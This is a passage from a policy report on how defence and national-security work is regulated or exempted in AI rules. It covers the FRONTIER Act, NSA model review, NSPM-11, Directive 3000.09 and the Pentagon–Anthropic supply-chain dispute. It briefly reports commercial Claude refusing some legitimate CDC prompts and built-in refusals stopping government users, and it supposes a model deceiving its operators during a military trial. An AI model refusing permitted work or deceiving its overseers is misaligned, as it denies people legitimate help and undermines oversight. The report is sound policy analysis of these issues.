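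Congress would receive notice of such an order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The bill sends these notices to the commerce and judiciary committees but not to the armed services and intelligence committees, which know the most about military AI.

The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. This would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations.

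The bill's prospects in this Congress look poor. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it draws on a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills with committee approval had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

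### Civilian models under NSA review

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directed officials to set up a voluntary review of AI models before release. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting several other officials and considering results from a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.

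The developer of a covered model can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the scheme as "voluntary in form" but said it created significant new government machinery. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced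 cyber capabilities. Developers therefore know that the government may act even if they don't volunteer, which is a reason to take seriously Conner's description of the system as "de facto" licensing.

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework's release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of a preview, which would give the big companies a head start in meeting the rules.

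The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner said it was also unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter to allied countries that run their own safety tests.

The order brings civilian models into a process that security agencies help to run. It is not an exemption, which would take defence work out of a civilian safety process. But the public has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot see the test or check how strictly officials apply it.

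The NSA has far more expertise in hacking than most civilian regulators, which is a good reason to involve it. There is also good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing the benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to get the result they want. But neither point explains why the government can't publish the rules for taking part.

The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. The Congressional Research Service says the review aims to give agencies time to examine models for both offensive and defensive cyber uses. The NSA may therefore want to use the same dangerous capabilities it is assessing. The Atomic Energy Commission had a comparable problem because it promoted the reactors it licensed, but unlike the commission, the NSA has no power under this order to refuse a licence.

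The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never qualify for review. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before and after release, but they did not include every frontier developer or require public results.

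The order does not exempt models that developers build only for defence agencies. But its 30-day window runs until a model is released to other trusted partners, and a model built only for defence agencies might never be released to any. A separate presidential memorandum, signed three days later, covers AI for national security work.

### The Council of Europe and three national laws

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It treats defence and national security differently, while the national laws mostly group them together.

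| Text | What it leaves out | What limits the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | All matters relating to national defence. Countries may also choose not to apply it to work that protects their national security | National security work must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI for national defence or national security | The AI must be solely for those purposes, and a presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies |
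| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | National security and defence work, including some cybersecurity and police activity | The work must still respect fundamental rights and constitutional freedoms |
| Vietnam's AI law, 2025 | AI activity for defence, security or government cryptography | The activity must serve only those purposes |

The convention's defence exclusion is the broadest in the table because it sets no conditions and has no limiting word such as "solely". The negotiators had little choice, since the organisation's 1949 founding statute puts national defence outside its scope.

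The convention's drafters had more freedom over national security, and they used it to attach conditions to the exemption. These conditions add few new duties, because countries must obey human rights law anyway, but they make it harder for a government to claim that the convention lets it ignore that law. The convention also covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake.

South Korea's exclusion looks the most like the EU's, except that the government must specify by decree which AI it covers, rather than leaving suppliers to judge their own purpose. This makes the boundary easier to check, as long as the decree is precise. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because the Korean law requires developers of the most computationally demanding AI to identify and reduce risks throughout the AI's life.

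Italy's law applies alongside the EU AI Act, so its exclusion affects only the extra rules Italy has added. The exclusion's condition about constitutional rights partly substitutes for the rules it removes, and the AI Act has no comparable substitute. The condition could help someone whom an intelligence agency had wrongly identified, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to connect to a weapon.

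The word "security" in Vietnam's exemption could be read broadly. The Ministry of Public Security handles both state security and ordinary policing, so officials may find it easy to describe a police system as security work. Most commercial products should still fall under the law, because the exemption covers only AI that serves excluded purposes and no others.

None of these texts excludes a civilian product just because a military is one of its customers, so the main gap is systems that only militaries use.

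### A scientific panel that cannot study military AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, somewhat as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, and the General Assembly discusses military AI separately.

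Because the panel has no power to regulate, this limit doesn't exempt anyone from a safety rule, but it does restrict what governments can learn from the panel. For example, the panel can review evidence that a civilian model is good at finding software flaws, but a study of how armies use that ability would fall outside its mandate.

Military powers would have been less likely to accept a panel that could examine their weapons programmes, and its scientists would have struggled to get reliable data from them. But limiting the panel to civilian AI is awkward for frontier models, because the same model can have both military and civilian users. If a model deceived its operators during a military trial, the cause could also be present in the civilian version, but the panel might have no mandate to ask about the trial.

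## Which rules govern AI inside defence programmes?

The main rules for AI inside US defence programmes are a presidential memorandum and the Pentagon's own directives, so the arrangement is mostly self-regulation. For autonomous weapons these rules are stricter in places than California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, because senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. But the published rules contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk from a general-purpose model that an agency runs on a classified network.

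### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually called NSM-25, to speed up defence use of AI while limiting the riskiest uses. It made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that volunteered frontier models for testing. The institute's tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. The Energy Department led on nuclear risk, and other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields.

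A companion framework set the restrictions on the government's own use of AI and banned some uses outright. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or let it replace the human role in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and under the supervision of trained staff.

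Agencies could pursue other "high-impact" uses if they followed safeguards such as a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. These uses included AI that helps design or test chemical or biological materials that might unintentionally be turned into weapons, and malicious software that AI could rewrite without human oversight. Both are close to the catastrophic risks in SB 53, so these safeguards were probably US defence's closest equivalent to a frontier safety rule.

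The framework had weak points. Officials could waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct critical operations, and some of the bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the companion framework. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no public list of high-impact uses and no special safeguards for chemical or biological work. Its bans are fewer and more general, and forbid defence and intelligence agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

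The framework's ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions is also gone, but the principle remains in statute. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and a memorandum cannot repeal a statute.

Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions are sensible. For example, people must be able to monitor and correct a controllable system, and a robust one must keep working outside its intended conditions. But the memorandum sets no failure rate or test score, and it doesn't require agencies to assess what a model could help someone do. A model that reliably gave expert advice on making a pathogen could meet all four definitions.

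Agencies must also test and validate their AI. The memorandum is less clear about whether they must report incidents. It defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. A separate policy that the President ordered for national security systems must include reporting requirements, which might cover AI incidents.

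The strongest provisions concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modifications has a good safety rationale, because an unannounced update can invalidate earlier tests. The rule against blocking is harder to judge. It is meant to stop a supplier from switching off software in the middle of a battle, but it may also prevent a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a deployed model from withdrawing it without the customer's consent.

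Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The termination clause looks aimed mainly at companies that restrict how the armed forces use their models. A January order had already called for suppliers to accept "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic for refusing. In principle, a company could also lose its contract for supplying unreliable AI.

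The President also ordered a classified annex. NSM-25 had one too. Outsiders can't tell whether the new annex adds safeguards or removes them. Under a clause that presidents routinely include, the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a member of the public cannot use it to sue an agency that skips a test.

### Have the promised policies appeared?

The memorandum's 90-day deadline fell on 3 September and its 120-day deadline on 3 October. The best-known document due in September was a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not seem to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

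That doesn't prove the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the President ordered an update but did not say it had to be public. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members may know more than the public.

The policy on AI in national security systems may matter more for frontier models than the weapons directive, because it would apply to far more than weapons. It was also due in September. The President asked for it to match the government's civilian AI rules as far as appropriate. For high-impact uses, those rules require testing before use, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. If the drafters followed them closely, much of what the 2024 framework required could return.

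The documents due in October include a joint strategy on AI risk, which contains baseline security practices, and a set of standard methods for testing AI. Both go to White House officials before publication, and agencies have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". Agencies could therefore meet the October deadline without the public seeing anything.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pressing ahead with a new command that combines the services' drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the Defense Secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

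### A useful modernisation, or a removal of safeguards?

The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and left the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers. This argument has some merit, because access to several models makes it easier to drop a bad one, and common testing methods would be an improvement if agencies now use different ones.

Annual reviews also make sense for a technology that changes this fast. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11 puts Directive 3000.09 on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A revision need not loosen the directive. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring more AI under the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions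 rather than starting again.

Critics mainly see a loss of safeguards. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

In a letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was long enough to analyse how the changes might endanger US troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. An enemy might also manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, and the United States could lose access to foreign bases as a result.

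Judging by the public text, the critics have the better case, because general principles have replaced the specific limits. The modernisers could still be right, but that depends on documents outsiders haven't seen, and the Pentagon's leadership has given little reason to expect those documents to be strict. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

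### The 2023 rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as well as less autonomous ones. It doesn't ban these weapons but requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot.

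A new autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

1. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approve it before formal development.
2. The developers test its hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. It must keep to the time and area that its operators intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions.
3. Three senior officials approve it again before the armed forces can use it.
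4. If its algorithms, targets or missions later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, it needs both approvals again.

Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, do not need the senior approvals. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

It is hard to tell how demanding this is in practice. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, seven years after the first version, and concluded that the 2023 revision added no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has said little since then about how it applies the policy.

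The directive's scope is a bigger problem for frontier AI. It leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. It wouldn't require approval for an AI agent that broke into foreign power grids on its own, or for a chatbot that helped plan a military campaign. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

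### Lawyers, inspectors and Congress

Pentagon lawyers must review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon before the department buys or modifies it. They check that it complies with US and international law, especially the law of war. For example, a weapon that can't be aimed at soldiers rather than civilians should fail. The review does constrain weapons, but it isn't designed to test whether a model might deceive its operators or help an insider build a bomb. A general-purpose model may never get such a review, because the department didn't buy it as a weapon.

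The Pentagon's inspector general can audit AI programmes and investigate complaints. The Defense Secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, produced the best public evidence of how the Pentagon follows its AI guidelines. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's October review of 10 out of more than 300 projects. Some of the projects identify targets and others process surveillance. GAO asked an official from each project about six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

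Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The Pentagon office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets aren't binding, so the officials weren't admitting to breaking a rule. The staffing figure is still fairly damning, because officials told GAO that access to people who understood the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing but had not done so by 22 October.

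Congress also sets some rules directly. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. It also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, who will write policy on the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. That committee is the most obvious place for the Pentagon to deal with catastrophic risk. Lawmakers are considering further rules for the next defence bill.

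### Civilian and defence duties compared

The table compares duties for frontier models under the two civilian laws with the public rules for US defence programmes. A company that sells the same model to civilian and defence customers still has its civilian duties, so the defence column matters most for models and modifications that only the government uses.

| Duty | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | US defence programmes |
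|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, for large developers | Developers following the code of practice give their plan to the AI Office | Nothing comparable is public |
| Catastrophic risk assessment | Yes, except for lawful federal activity | Yes, as part of assessing systemic risk | No general duty is public. Weapons testing covers failures and unintended attacks |
| Incident reporting | To the state, normally within 15 days | To the AI Office | NSPM-11 orders reporting requirements, but their content is unclear |
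| Outside testing | Not required | The code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | Pentagon testers outside the project, for major weapons |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on serious safety risks | Yes, for people who report breaches of the Act | Separate laws for troops, civilian staff and contractors, with narrower routes for classified information |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of contracts. NSPM-11 sets no fines |
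| Approval before use | No | No | Yes, for most autonomous weapons |
| Security | Developers explain how they protect their models from theft | Developers must protect their models | Weapons need cybersecurity and protection against tampering |

The defence rules are clearly stricter about operational testing. Neither civilian law requires a developer to test its model in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, or to get a government official's approval before release. Security is probably stricter too, since classified networks and vetted staff make theft harder, though theft by an insider is still possible.

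The Pentagon's operational test office is independent of the armed services that want the weapons, and it reports to Congress. This is better than letting project teams test their own weapons. But the office is part of the Defense Department, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, so fewer testers will have to cover increasingly complicated systems.

The gap in published rules is widest for catastrophic risk. An agency might well assess whether its fine-tuned model can design a pathogen, but no published rule now requires it to.

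### Britain's rules and the UN talks

Britain's Ministry of Defence also supervises its own compliance, but it does so under a published directive on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936. The directive covers AI across the ministry, not just weapons, and requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI. It creates no outside regulator. However, a treaty requires Britain to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never joined that treaty and does its reviews as a matter of policy.

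The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording of policies on human control. The British directive calls for "appropriate human oversight", and related British policy calls for "meaningful human control". NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Like the American phrase, these terms leave a lot to whoever decides what is appropriate. An army could reasonably claim to follow any of them while letting a weapon choose its own targets within a set area.

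Governments may eventually agree on more precise rules for autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Experts in international talks have not yet agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Even a strict treaty on such weapons would probably not cover a frontier model that an army uses for hacking, intelligence or planning, unless governments define the weapon to include the software behind it.

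## How much frontier AI is already used in defence, and on whose terms?

US defence and intelligence agencies already use frontier models, including in military operations. Private companies appear to train all of these models, which gives the companies some say over how agencies use them. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has demanded contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop two restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether that declaration was legal.

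### What is public about the scale

Much of the best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

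According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. These ceilings are spending limits, so they don't show how much the Pentagon actually bought.

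The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. About three million troops, civilian staff and contractors can use it, and the Pentagon said more than a million had done so by May 2026. That figure counts anyone who has tried the platform, and doesn't distinguish drafting a memo from planning an operation.

The Pentagon has also widened its choice of suppliers for classified networks. In May 2026 it announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. The nuclear weapons laboratories have their own arrangements, and in 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

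The Energy Department, which owns those laboratories, also runs the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the department's supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that help run experiments. National security is one of its stated aims. Twenty-four organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to collaborate by that December.

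The department has also planned a machine called Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At typical efficiency, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about two weeks. The government would then have enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it would still need the data, engineers and methods that the companies have.

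### Training, modifying, testing and using

Private companies train frontier models, mainly for civilian customers. No government seems to have announced one. Public institutions have trained smaller models, such as Apertus, from Swiss public universities, and Falcon 180B, from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. Their published sizes and training data imply that each used less than a tenth of California's training compute threshold for frontier models. A defence exemption therefore has little effect on training today, because developers that sell to civilians still have to follow civilian rules. It would matter much more if a government trained a frontier model only for its own use.

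Modifying a model is often the supplier's job. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has only a limited version of the safeguards, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores.

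There are good reasons to make a separate version of a model for government use. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But a modified model may behave differently from the one that civilian testers examined, so an exemption matters more for a modified model than it does for training.

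Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, Pentagon staff and outside cloud providers test the model's security and performance. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise these evaluations. The tests are a useful check on reliability, but they would not necessarily reveal whether a modified model could help an insider make a weapon.

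Some government testing does address catastrophic risk. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme has tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the White House was also developing undisclosed safety measures with companies.

The models are **used** on government and contractor systems, where the supplier may see nothing. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change a model or shut it down once it is in place. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. Both the EU's exclusion and California's exception for lawful federal activity apply most directly to use. If neither a regulator nor the supplier can see what an agency does with a model, it is mostly up to the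 agency to notice misuse.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

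An "any lawful use" term makes the law the only limit on how an agency can use a supplier's AI. This sounds modest, since it doesn't require the supplier to help the agency break the law. But many AI safety laws exempt defence, so the term permits more than it would if those laws applied to military AI.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

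Anthropic's reason for refusing to let Claude conduct autonomous warfare was mostly technical. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that the model was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a manufacturer is well placed to warn about.

The objection to surveillance was more political. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is plausible, since agencies can already buy location data that they might need a warrant to demand. But the objection rests on a judgment about what the law should forbid, and a company has less authority to make that judgment for the public than to describe its own product's faults. Anthropic also had a technical concern, that Claude might collect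 more information about Americans than its user intended.

### How a contract dispute became a security designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms.

He threatened that the Pentagon might label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop working with it, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

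Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, known as Section 3252, lets the Defense Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could allow the government to exclude a supplier from all federal contracts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

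Anthropic sued on 9 March. It presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That could be much more than its Pentagon agreement was worth.

Negotiations continued after the designation. The next day, 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei by email that "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cybersecurity work. The continued talks and the reported deployment make it harder to believe that officials seriously feared sabotage.

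### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a fair process. She also found that the designation violated Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

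The government's main written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim, conceding that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin saw no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

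A week later Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The separate designation under the 2018 Act remained in force because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review it.

That court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 Act much more broadly than Anthropic had. The Act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive.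 CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The appeals court majority found enough evidence of a risk to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

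On free speech, the majority looked at the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. The Pentagon acted against the company only after it refused a contract term, and Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this part of the opinion at length.

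Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the Act and did not address the free speech question. She wrote that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. In her view, the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is automatically a risk.

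Henderson's reading fits the words around "manipulate" better, since sabotage and malicious functions both suggest hostility. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose. The majority's point about timing is stronger. It explains why the Pentagon ended the relationship in February, but does less to explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

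The courts disagree partly because they ruled under different statutes, but their conclusions about retaliation are hard to reconcile. ABC News reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision. Anthropic could therefore have the broader sanctions overturned and still be shut out of Pentagon systems under the 2018 Act.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

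### The Pentagon's argument about dependence

An army that relies on one company's model for planning has a problem if that company can object to how the army fights. The six-month phase-out of Claude suggests that the Pentagon could not replace it immediately. Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use, but it decides how to train the next version and whether to renew the contract.

Built-in refusals add to the uncertainty, because testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss one that the model would refuse in an emergency. At the May hearing, Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

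Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If so, this would be unworkable in a fast-moving battle. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the company was offering flexibility and had never tried to stop an operation. One of its executives did question the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

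There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

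These arguments are a good reason to keep several suppliers and to drop one whose terms don't suit the mission, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The arguments are a much weaker reason to cut Anthropic off from companies that happen to have defence contracts. They also apply to every AI supplier to some extent, because any model can refuse a request or fail unexpectedly.

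### What other developers accepted

Other large developers accepted broader terms, although some negotiated their own limits. The full text of most contracts is not public, so the table relies partly on company statements and press reports.

| Developer | Published policy on military use | Terms for US defence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General usage policy, with exceptions for some government customers | Allowed offensive cyber operations but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
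| OpenAI | Dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" use in January 2024 | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Google | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025 | Reportedly any lawful government purpose, with a statement about intended use but no veto |
| Meta | Has allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models since November 2024 | Users can download Llama and run it themselves |

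xAI also reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work in February 2026.

OpenAI announced its classified agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It said the contract barred the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. It later added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept some technical control because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff.

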